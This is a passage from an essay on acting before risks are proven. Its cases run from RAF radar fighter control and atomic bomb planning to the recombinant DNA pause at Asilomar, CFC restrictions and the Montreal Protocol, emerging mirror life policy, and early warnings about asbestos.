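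By July 1940, a coastal radar station that detected a raid forming over France reported its distance, position and height to the filter room. Staff there gave the raid a number and sent the corrected track to operations rooms around the country. A regional headquarters, called a group, ordered squadrons into the air, and a local controller steered them by radio, much as the navigators at Biggin Hill had done. The fighter leader took charge once he saw the enemy, and afterwards the controller could guide the pilots home. The radar stations faced only out to sea, so some 30,000 observers tracked the raid over land.

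Fighter Command had about 600 modern fighters, against nearly 1,000 German single-engined fighters and more than 1,400 bombers. With guidance from the ground, it didn't have to keep many of its fighters in the air searching for the enemy. Adolf Galland, a leading German fighter pilot, said that radar and fighter control gave the British an advantage his side never overcame. Operators still made mistakes. On 15 August 1940, inexperienced operators in the north estimated an attack at about 30 aircraft, but the fighters met more than 100.

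It's hard to be sure that any one technique won the Battle of Britain, though the Air Ministry history credits Biggin Hill with one that did. Christopher Foxley-Norris, an RAF pilot in the battle, later had to write a staff college exercise about it, and found that by all the usual considerations the Germans should have won. His superior told him to "fudge it". Radar and fighter control may explain why the Germans lost, but their own mistakes also mattered, such as switching their attacks from airfields to London. It's easier to defend the more modest claim that without the exercises, the RAF would have had radar stations in 1939 but far less idea of how to use them.

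The plan was weakest at night. In February 1936 Watson-Watt had predicted that if radar worked by day, the enemy would attack in darkness or cloud. But in April 1937 the experimenters were still reluctant to try night interceptions because they were so much harder. Getting a pilot within three miles of a bomber is little help if he can't see it. From September to mid-November 1940, an average of 160 German bombers attacked London each night. The RAF had foreseen night attacks more than four years earlier but had no effective way to intercept the bombers when they came. It needed a ground radar that showed a controller both aircraft on one screen, and a radar set small enough for a fighter to carry. The first of the new ground radars began regular work on 18 October, and 12 were working by January 1941. Campbell dates effective airborne sets to 1941.

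Some failures had nothing to do with radar. Wood says that Fighter Command had no organised service for rescuing pilots from the sea, and its fighters didn't carry dinghies. This gap was easy to miss in exercises because nobody was shot down. The RAF had also taught its fighter pilots tight formations for attacking unescorted bombers. After France fell, German fighters could escort the bombers across the Channel, which made these formations dangerous. The method of guiding fighters still worked because it relied only on knowing where the enemy was.

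The radar plans were useful for several reasons. The planners needed to know only what information radar would provide, not how it worked, so they could simulate that information with ordinary aircraft. They could measure success in miles and minutes, and a failed interception wasted only some fuel and an afternoon. Most of what they learned would have been useful even if radar had worked poorly, because better plotting and radio control also helped fighters respond to reports from observers. The planners at Biggin Hill had also already agreed that the system's purpose was to help Britain intercept enemy bombers.

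### Preparing to drop an untested bomb

American planners also started with the few things they could specify. They did not know whether an atomic bomb would work, but its designers could estimate its size and weight. In late 1943 engineers began adapting a B-29, the largest American bomber, to carry a plutonium bomb about 17 feet long. They tested the aircraft with dummy bombs in California in March 1944, and one came loose early and fell onto the closed bomb doors. A few months later the designers found that this type of plutonium bomb would not work. The remaining two designs were shorter, so the engineers changed the aircraft again.

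In December 1944 the US Army Air Forces formed the 509th Composite Group, a special unit of about 1,800 people under Colonel Paul Tibbets. The crews practised dropping a single heavy bomb from a great height and then turning sharply away, and most of them didn't know why. In July 1945 they dropped bombs on Japan that had the shape and weight of the plutonium bomb but contained ordinary explosive. Like the position reports at Biggin Hill, these bombs were substitutes that let people practise the real procedure.

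A Target Committee of officers and scientists first met in late April 1945. It looked for large urban areas that earlier bombing had not wrecked, and its shortlist included Kyoto and Hiroshima. The best height for the explosion depended on the bomb's power, which nobody knew. The committee expected the uranium bomb to release the equivalent of 5,000 to 15,000 tons of TNT, so it asked for fuses with four height settings. This small conditional plan was successful, as the bomb released the equivalent of about 13,000 tons, which was within the expected range.

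The committee also wanted the first explosion to be spectacular enough for the whole world to recognise the weapon's importance. This was already a strategic choice, although it wasn't the committee's job to ask how other countries would respond.

The Interim Committee, which Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, created in May 1945 to consider the bomb's consequences after the war, was responsible for that question. On 31 May its members discussed how to use the bomb and favoured dropping it without warning on a war factory surrounded by workers' houses. In June they asked four scientists, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi, Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, whether a harmless demonstration could persuade Japan to surrender. Ord says the four considered many suggestions and reluctantly concluded that none would work.

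The first test took place in New Mexico on 16 July, and parts of the uranium bomb left San Francisco by ship that same morning. Tibbets's crew dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August. By the end of the year, the bomb had killed about 140,000 people. The plutonium bomb that another crew dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August killed about 60% as many. The preparation had made it possible to use a nuclear weapon 21 days after the first test, which left very little time for anyone to reconsider.

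### Strategic advice kept out or ignored

Few people had been free to think about these consequences earlier. In 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, told Roosevelt that British scientists advised their government on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt decided not to allow this in the United States and appointed a small political committee instead. Bush then told the atomic scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. According to his diaries, he did this partly to silence Lawrence and Compton. Four years later both men were on the panel that advised on a demonstration of the bomb. The panel told the government that its members had no special competence in political or military matters.

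Ord thinks the ban was a serious mistake because the scientists were doing much of the best thinking on the subject and the politicians had so little time for it. He suggests that the government could have commissioned papers from the scientists and made clear that it did not have to follow them.

Niels Bohr thought the Americans and British should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, so that all three could agree on controls and avoid an arms race. In 1944 he put his case to Roosevelt and Churchill. Ord says Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but Churchill then rejected the idea. Roosevelt may only have been polite. That September he and Churchill signed a private note that ruled out telling the world about the bomb and called for inquiries to make sure Bohr was not leaking information to the Russians.

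Bohr's plan would have given away less than it seemed to, because Soviet spies had already obtained a great deal. In 1944 the head of the Soviet programme noted that the latest batch of stolen documents ran to about 3,000 pages. Churchill could not have known that the secret he was guarding had already leaked. Ord doubts that anyone can say whether sharing it would have prevented the Cold War, or whether sharing it looked wise given what was known at the time.

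In Chicago, a group under the physicist James Franck finished a report for the secretary of war on 11 June 1945. They argued that the United States could not keep its lead for long, since other countries had good physicists and could find uranium. They thought a rival would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. They also expected a surprise attack on Japan to destroy the trust needed for international control. They therefore recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of many nations. General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans.

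On 17 July Szilárd and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had seen the full terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them. The petition went through James Byrnes, who opposed the idea and became secretary of state around that time, and it never reached the president. Groves responded by acting against Szilárd and dismissing many of the people who had signed.

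The first well-known book on nuclear strategy, *The Absolute Weapon*, came out in 1946. In it, Bernard Brodie of Yale argued that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars but must now be to prevent them. To deter a nuclear attack, a country would have to be able to hit back after one. Frisch and Peierls had made much the same point in 1940.

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country, and no state could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. It also objected to losing its veto and distrusted an authority in which the Americans and their allies could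 easily outvote it. In December ten of the twelve countries on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission backed the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan was never adopted.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied this episode in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), found that radical proposals for control can win wide support when a technology threatens everyone, but that some of this support is weak or cynical. Secrecy made informed discussion harder, and policymakers mostly muddled through. By the time of Baruch's speech, the Americans also had a monopoly to lose by going first, and the Soviets had a large bomb programme that inspectors would have exposed.

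### The assumptions in the plans

Planning for the bomb made some choices look already settled. The programme had begun out of fear of a German bomb, but when Germany surrendered in May 1945, the work continued with Japan as the target. Under the order of 25 July, the air force was to drop the first bomb after about 3 August and further ones as soon as they were ready. This order already covered the bombing of Nagasaki, so nobody had to decide on it separately.

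The money already spent also created pressure to use the bomb. Szilárd recalled Byrnes saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord calls this a terrible reason for dropping a bomb, and we can't tell how much it influenced the decision. The decision model treated the cost of preparation as wasted if the danger didn't appear. It left out the risk, illustrated here, that people who have paid for a large early commitment may look for a reason to use the resulting capability.

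The usual justification for the bombings was that an invasion of Japan would have killed far more people. This depended on the Allied demand for unconditional surrender, which the Japanese government particularly opposed. Roosevelt probably made the demand deliberately in January 1943, since his notes for the occasion contained the phrase and he had already discussed it with his military chiefs. He later called it a slip of the tongue, as Ord does. Either way, the officers planning the attack inherited the demand and had no reason to examine it. The Allies' final warning to Japan, in late July, did not mention a new kind of weapon.

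The plans for the atomic bomb were not completely rigid. Stimson removed Kyoto from the target list because of its cultural importance, and after Nagasaki Truman ordered the military not to drop any more atomic bombs without his approval. Both changes required a very senior person to step in, whereas the people using the radar plans could change them as part of their routine work. A controller who missed a bomber would try something else the next day.

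### What scientists checked and what they missed

Physicists checked early whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere because the possibility was so alarming. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Ord treats this as a potential existential risk, one that could have ended human civilisation. Hans Bethe soon worked out that this chain reaction was extremely unlikely.

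Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). Fusion could spread through the air only if it released more energy than the burning air lost as radiation. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacted far more readily than it probably did. Even so, the losses were larger than the gains at every temperature. The two were closest at temperatures well beyond those of the bombs under consideration, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. They still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

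This check succeeded, although the published version came a year after the explosions it concerned. The question suited calculation because answering it meant comparing two quantities in a known gas. But wrong assumptions can make a calculation wrong, as scientists learned in 1954 from their mistake about lithium in the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test.

That test also showed the world how far fallout, the radioactive material that an explosion throws into the air, could travel before coming down. Radioactive ash from Castle Bravo fell on inhabited islands in the Pacific and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, more than 80 miles from the explosion. All 23 crew members became ill and one died. The American government later said that the fallout had seriously contaminated about 7,000 square miles.

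By the Castle Bravo test in 1954, scientists had known about the danger of fallout in principle for 14 years. Frisch and Peierls warned in 1940 that wind would carry a deadly radioactive cloud for several miles. The Target Committee told aircrews to avoid the cloud, and before the New Mexico test the army prepared to evacuate people living nearby. But scientists had not appreciated the scale of the danger. The Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs exploded high above the ground and drew up relatively little soil, so most of the radioactive material spread thinly. Castle Bravo was about a thousand times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, and it exploded on a coral reef and turned the coral into dust.

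Nuclear winter went unnoticed for much longer. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would set fire to cities and forests, and that the smoke could block much of the sunlight. The next year Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues used computer models to estimate that land temperatures after a large war could fall to between −15 and −25°C. Later studies in the 1980s found less cooling, and scientists still disagree about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. By 1983 the nuclear powers had built tens of thousands of warheads and had planned their use for decades without considering an effect that might starve people in countries that had not been bombed.

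Physicists checked the danger from the explosion itself. They recognised fallout but underestimated it, and they missed the danger from what the explosions would burn and where the smoke would go. Old forecasts of technology show a similar pattern.

### Whether anyone could have settled the strategy earlier

There is a serious case that strategic thinking could not have achieved much before 1945. Nobody knew how many bombs the factories would produce or, until the New Mexico test, how powerful they would be. Planners could hardly have asked about nuclear winter when the United States had two or three bombs, and no one had the computers or climate models to answer the question. The reach of fallout became obvious only with bombs far larger than those of 1945. Earlier planners might have reached confident but wrong answers that later governments could have found hard to abandon.

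International control also depended on what Stalin would accept, a political question that study in Chicago or Washington could not settle. A wide debate was impossible while the bomb was secret. Baruch had an open forum and a year of public discussion after Hiroshima, and his plan still failed. The same plan seems unlikely to have succeeded in 1944 merely because its authors had started sooner.

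For these reasons, nobody could have produced a complete strategy, but some of the most important questions could be answered without a test or Stalin's agreement. The Franck group used what everyone knew about physics and industry to estimate correctly how long the American lead would last. Bush and his colleague James Conant gave Stimson a similar estimate in September 1944 and proposed an international exchange of information. A government that took an estimate of three or four years seriously could at least have prepared two plans, one for an agreement with the Soviet Union and another for living with a Soviet bomb. It could also have decided who would review the use of the weapon if Germany surrendered first.

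Such plans would have required little more than a few informed people to write papers and a few officials to read them. The American government came to accept this during the Cold War, when it paid RAND to think about nuclear strategy.

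## Warnings acted on before the harm was proven: recombinant DNA, ozone and mirror life

The American government told the scientists building the atomic bomb to keep out of policy. In 1974 a group of biologists did get involved, asking their colleagues to stop certain experiments before anything had gone wrong. In 1978 the American government banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from most spray cans before anyone had measured damage to the ozone layer. Since 2024 scientists have been trying to prevent the creation of mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, although nobody yet knows how to make such an organism.

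### The pause in gene splicing

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. To copy the new molecule, they usually put it into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to do this with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He dropped the plan after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

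Scientists at a conference in 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers of recombinant DNA, and Berg chaired the committee that replied. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the committee's letter in *Science* of 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee worried that altered *E. coli* might pass the new genes to other bacteria and spread them among people, animals or plants.

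The committee admitted that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that a pause would delay some worthwhile experiments and perhaps prevent others. It asked researchers to wait only until someone had assessed the hazards or found a way to stop the molecules from spreading. The 11 signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped to invent the technique.

The letter had no legal force, and many scientists protested. Even so, the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says everyone observed the pause. Time's *DOOMSDAY* compared the letter to the physicists' appeal of 1939 to stop publishing atomic data. That appeal failed, but the biologists had an easier task because they were not expecting a war with a rival who might use the results. Most American researchers in the field also depended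 on money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so anyone who broke the pause might have lost funding as well as their reputation.

### Matching containment to risk

In February 1975 about 150 scientists and some lawyers met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether the pause should end. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume, with safeguards matched to the estimated risk. Because nobody could estimate the risk well, it recommended that the rules start strict and change as knowledge improved.

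The proposed safeguards for recombinant DNA research had four levels of containment. The lowest required researchers to wear laboratory coats and not eat or smoke at the bench. The next level banned sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth and required safety cabinets for work that produced fine droplets. The moderate level added gloves and low air pressure in the room, so that air flowed in rather than out. The highest level required air locks, a shower on leaving, and treatment of the waste and exhaust air.

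The source of the DNA largely determined the containment level. Researchers could use the lowest level for bacteria that already exchanged genes in nature. DNA from warm-blooded animals might contain unknown viruses, so it needed at least the moderate level. Some experiments stayed off limits, including any that copied DNA from highly dangerous germs or used genes for toxins. Researchers also had to postpone batches of more than 10 litres if the products might be harmful.

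Laboratories have accidents, so the organisers also wanted bacteria that could barely survive outside. The NIH adopted this idea in its June 1976 guidelines, which required that in one grade of weakened bacteria, no more than one in 100 million could preserve the new DNA in a natural environment. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama bred a strain of *E. coli* that needed chemicals rarely found in the human gut. If one bacterium in 1,000 escaped the laboratory and one in 100 million could survive outside, one in 100 billion would do both, provided the two barriers failed independently.

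The guidelines ended the pause and turned a voluntary agreement into a condition of federal grants. They did not bind companies that used their own money, though many said they would comply. Congress considered several bills to cover everyone but passed none.

### What became of the fears

Later evidence was mostly reassuring. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ by accident. NIH researchers then tested one of the original fears by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. They reported in 1979 that the virus was far less infectious in this form than on its own. Biologists had also discovered that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove, so a bacterium is less likely to use such a gene by chance.

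The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Since then researchers have done vast numbers of them without causing any known outbreak. Most of this work took place after the rules had loosened, so it is better evidence of safety than a few quiet years under strict rules would have been. The fear was mostly a false alarm for ordinary gene splicing, but it remains reasonable for a few experiments. The NIH still requires special approval for some of the experiments that worried the committee in 1974, such as giving a dangerous germ resistance to a drug that doctors need.

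The pause delayed most laboratories by about seven months, and the rules that followed delayed some for longer. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to copy the human insulin gene, but no suitable high-security laboratory was available nearby. The team flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, and found after weeks of work that rat DNA had contaminated its samples. Genentech, a young company, had assembled its insulin genes chemically, so it did not face the same restriction and succeeded first.

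Critics say that the scientists at Asilomar set the agenda too narrowly, treating the danger as one of accidental escape, which better laboratories could reduce. The organisers deliberately left out biological weapons and changes to human genes. Berg later said that they had little time and that such uses seemed too far off. Leaving out weapons looks worse in hindsight because the Soviet Union was starting a large secret programme to make germs deadlier through genetic engineering. The public had little say until 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard for several months. A panel of residents studied the evidence and recommended letting the work continue with extra precautions.

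The participants at Asilomar were competent to answer the question they chose, and their answer was easy to correct. Their success does not show that researchers can be trusted to decide which questions to address.

### Chlorofluorocarbons before the ozone hole

CFCs were developed as safer refrigerants. Early refrigerators used gases that could poison people or catch fire. In 1928 a team led by Thomas Midgley found a CFC that was neither toxic nor flammable. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans, foam and air conditioning.

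In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected CFCs in the air far out over the Atlantic. In 1973 he and his colleagues wrote that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard" because they were so inert and dilute. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where such stable gases would end up, and published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974.

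CFCs do not dissolve in rain or react with much in the lower atmosphere, so they slowly drift up to the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms (Cl). Each atom can then destroy ozone (O₃), the gas that shields the ground from most of this light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again after destroying ozone, so it can repeat the cycle many thousands of times. Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs might stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. If so, a government that waited for measurable damage would face decades of further damage from gas already released.

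In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued releases of CFCs would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer, with a range of 2 to 20%. Nobody had yet detected a loss of ozone from CFCs. By 1977 scientists using balloons had found chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, which supported the proposed mechanism for ozone loss but didn't show how much ozone would disappear.

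In 1978 the American government banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans, which had accounted for about half of the country's use. The government was in a good position to act because the United States was the world's largest user of CFCs and only a few companies made them. Consumers had already started to avoid sprays, and manufacturers could switch to pumps or to other propellants that were often cheaper. Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans, while the European Community agreed to a smaller cut.

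Governments did much less about refrigerators, foam and solvents, for which substitutes were harder to find. An American proposal in 1980 to cap total production was never adopted. By the mid-1980s, growth in these uses had offset most of the worldwide reduction from sprays. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that promised cooperation on research but required no cuts.

Falling scientific estimates also made further action harder to justify. The Academy's figure for eventual ozone loss rose to about 16% in 1979, then fell to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984, the lowest since the warning.

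### Chlorofluorocarbons after the ozone hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. The models behind the Academy's estimates had not predicted this because they left out reactions on the surface of cloud particles in the very cold polar stratosphere. These reactions turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone quickly once sunlight returns. Molina and Rowland were right that chlorine was a danger, though they were wrong about where and how fast the worst ozone loss would occur.

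On 16 September 1987 in Montreal, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to halve their use of five CFCs by 1999. Scientists were still flying aircraft over Antarctica to find out what caused the ozone hole, and two weeks later they announced strong evidence that CFCs were responsible. Officially, the negotiators relied on the older forecast of gradual ozone loss around the world. The hole must have made that forecast harder to ignore, but it is hard to say how much it changed the agreement.

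The Montreal Protocol worked largely because its members could revise it. From 1990, expert panels had to review the science, technology and economics at least every four years. A two-thirds majority of members could then order faster cuts in the chemicals already covered, without every country ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 the members agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. Poorer countries had more time and received money to help them switch. The protocol fits Collingridge's idea of a correctable decision, though it became stricter over time while the rules on recombinant DNA became looser.

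Ozone over most of the world should return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and ozone over Antarctica by about 2066, according to a United Nations-backed assessment in 2022. Some of the substitutes, called HFCs, do not destroy ozone but later turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 countries amended the protocol to reduce them too.

Before they knew of the ozone hole, governments stopped the uses of CFCs that were easiest to replace, but they did not agree on binding worldwide cuts until after it was discovered. Two scientists who warned about mirror life were therefore only partly right when they wrote in Think Global Health that CFCs were an example of governments acting only after the damage.

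### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Proteins in living things consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, while DNA is right-handed. A mirror organism would have the opposite forms throughout. Existing life could not evolve into one because evolution would have to reverse all these molecules at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

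Researchers already make mirror proteins and pieces of mirror DNA. The body's enzymes cannot easily break these molecules down, so they could become long-lasting drugs. Some researchers also hoped to make whole mirror cells. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found two US government grants from 2019, totalling nearly $4 million, for work towards designing, building and "safely" deploying mirror cells.

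In *Danger in the mirror*, the journalist Tom Ireland (2026) quotes a 1992 warning in *Science* that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life". But nobody published a thorough study of the risks until December 2024, when 38 researchers, some of whom had wanted to create mirror life themselves, did so in the same journal.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that mirror *E. coli* should be able to grow on nutrients that have no handedness, because ordinary *E. coli* can. Such nutrients exist in the wild and inside animals. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut. The immune system normally kills them, but it relies on molecules that fit together, and mirror molecules may not fit. In experiments, mirror proteins have resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells use to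 recognise an invader, and have not reliably triggered antibodies.

Outside the body, viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might not be able to digest them. The bacteria might therefore spread like an invasive species and keep infecting people, animals and plants. Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They think doctors and farmers might protect some people and crops, but could not treat whole ecosystems.

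Using weakened bacteria helped to solve the recombinant DNA problem, but it would not be enough for mirror bacteria. Biologists could make mirror bacteria depend on a chemical found only in laboratories, which would reduce the risk of accidental escape. But once these bacteria existed, someone could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Asilomar's rules were about accidents, but anyone who wants to permit mirror bacteria must also consider deliberate misuse.

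Adamala and colleagues recommend that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They would also stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but would place no new restrictions on most work with individual mirror molecules. They think whole mirror bacteria would have limited benefits because chemists can make mirror molecules for drugs in other ways.

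Estimates of when scientists could create mirror life are uncertain. The warning put it at least ten years away, and Think Global Health gives a range of 10 to 30 years. That is a long time to prepare, but it may pass without any useful sign of danger. If someone creates a hardy mirror bacterium, the clearest sign will come when it may already be too late to control the bacterium.

### How strong the objections are

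Some scientists doubt that anyone could create a mirror organism soon, according to the MIT Technology Review article *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Speakers at an American workshop in September 2025 disagreed about whether mirror cells could survive in nature and said that significant evidence was lacking, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The threat from a cell that did survive is also uncertain. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British science advisers have pointed out that a mirror structure could make it harder for the immune system to stop a bacterium, but also harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

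Researchers can test parts of the argument against mirror bacteria without making anything dangerous. Ireland reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against them, but that the evidence on immune evasion is less certain. For example, the sugar chains that help the immune system recognise the body's own cells already vary in handedness between species. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, wants laboratories to check how the immune system reacts to mirror molecules. Reassuring results would considerably weaken the argument, but even good tests of molecules would not show how a living mirror cell behaves.

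The case for not creating mirror bacteria can be made without settling all of these questions. In the earlier decision model, if any clear sign comes too late, q is 1 and waiting has an expected loss of pL. Acting now has a loss of c, so acting is better than waiting whenever p is greater than c/L. For example, if the loss from giving up mirror bacteria is a thousandth of the loss from a disaster, acting now is better when the chance of disaster is above one in a thousand. This assumes that restraint works, and p has to include the chance that someone would otherwise create the bacteria.

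The same reasoning gives less support to wider limits, because they block more useful research. According to the UK Government's (2025) summary of an expert meeting, banning all research called "mirror life" could stop useful work on drugs and materials. Much of the disagreement concerns mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, so a mirror version could make drug molecules more cheaply, but it would also be a step towards a mirror cell. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, though he could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell.

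Speakers at the workshop also disagreed about how much closer a mirror ribosome would bring researchers to mirror life. One thought it might lead to self-replicating mirror systems, while others said significant technical obstacles would remain. A government cannot sensibly decide how strictly to regulate mirror ribosomes until this is better understood.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Scientists and funders acted first. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined the group that had issued the warning in signing a statement. The signatories agreed that nobody should create mirror life unless future research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. As far as the group behind the warning knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. In November 2025 Renaissance Philanthropy and other funders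 announced that they would not support such work. Britain's main public research funder went less far, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

International bodies mostly gave advice. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In February 2026, WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* distinguished self-replicating mirror organisms from individual mirror molecules, which are not the main concern, and noted that some scientists regard the mirror ribosome as a red line. The following month, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for international safeguards well before anyone could create such an organism. In early 2026, Fady was still disappointed that major scientific bodies had not put a moratorium in place.

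The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, prohibits federal funding for dangerous changes to biological agents, and a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in this category. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal funds for up to five years. The policy only encourages laboratories with no federal money to follow equivalent procedures, and stopping all privately funded work will require legislation. It generally allows purely computer-based design. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

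The footnote is a real restriction, but it is only a funding rule for one country, far from a complete policy on mirror life. Eleven days later, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) still wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not articulated policy responses, which overlooks the footnote.

On the same day, RAND published a more ambitious American strategy. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND recommends working with China and other scientific powers from the start, and favors openness over secrecy because the necessary materials and skills are available worldwide. It is skeptical of adjusting the rules as the science advances, since there may be few reliable warning signs. But some workshop speakers wanted to agree on technical milestones at which researchers would stop and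 review the evidence. If they can identify a clear milestone that comes well before a living mirror cell, a conditional plan could still be useful for research that doesn't need to be banned yet.

Scientists met again in Singapore on 28 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* called for global rules and for checks on orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. These checks could matter more than a promise by today's researchers not to create mirror life, because others might one day try.

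### What the cases share and what they can't prove

Restraint seems to have been easier because few people had to agree, some substitute was available, someone could explain how the harm would occur, and everyone could resume the activity if the warning proved wrong. The table also includes leaded petrol in 1925, when the company selling the additive suspended sales while a government committee investigated.

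| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | CFC sprays, 1978 | Mirror life, 2024 | Leaded petrol, 1925 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Yes, a small research field | Yes, a few large producers | Yes, for now | Yes, one company sold the additive |
| Substitutes | Partly, once biologists had weaker bacteria | Yes, pumps and other propellants | Yes, chemically made molecules | Yes, other anti-knock additives |
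| Specific mechanism | Partly, with many unknowns | Yes, with some direct support | Yes, but untested in whole cells | Yes, lead poisoning |
| Reversible pause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Leaded petrol met all four conditions, but the restraint lasted less than a year. The committee had about seven months, found no good grounds for a ban, and left most of the later research to the industry. So the four conditions are not enough to make restraint last. Who must supply the proof and who pays for the research may matter just as much.

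Whether governments need to control physical assets or knowledge may matter too. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He concluded that governments can control physical assets much more easily than knowledge, and that shared norms are important in every case. CFCs were made in factories that inspectors could count. Recombinant DNA was mostly a technique, so restraint depended on norms and grants. Creating mirror life is also a matter of technique, but for now it requires unusual ingredients that suppliers could monitor.

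These three cases were chosen because people acted early, so they cannot show why people acted. Explaining that would require comparing them with warnings that people ignored in similar circumstances, and with false alarms, which researchers have only partly counted. The cases also influenced one another, since the scientists worried about mirror life deliberately met at Asilomar, as the recombinant DNA researchers had. It is too soon to call mirror life a success, because nobody has yet had to give up an organism they could build. The pause on recombinant DNA may have prevented no harm. Ozone is the only case in which later evidence has confirmed both that the danger was real and that restraint reduced it.

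## False alarms, missed warnings and harm from acting early

Asilomar and the ozone treaty show that people can act on an early warning, but not how often early warnings are right. Finding that out would require counting missed warnings and false alarms across many cases. The nearest attempt is a pair of reports from the European Environment Agency. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) gives the histories of 14 hazards, all cases of missed warnings. The second volume (2013) adds more missed warnings and a chapter on false alarms.

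### Asbestos, 1898–1999

Companies began mining white asbestos, a fire-resistant mineral, in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles looked jagged and glass-like under a microscope. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that nobody refuted reports like hers, but officials ignored them.

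A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old patient who said that ten people had been in his workroom when he started there and that he was the only one still alive. Murray told a government inquiry about the case in 1906, but said that factories were now taking considerable trouble to control the dust. The inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease, and nobody checked whether the other nine workers had died.

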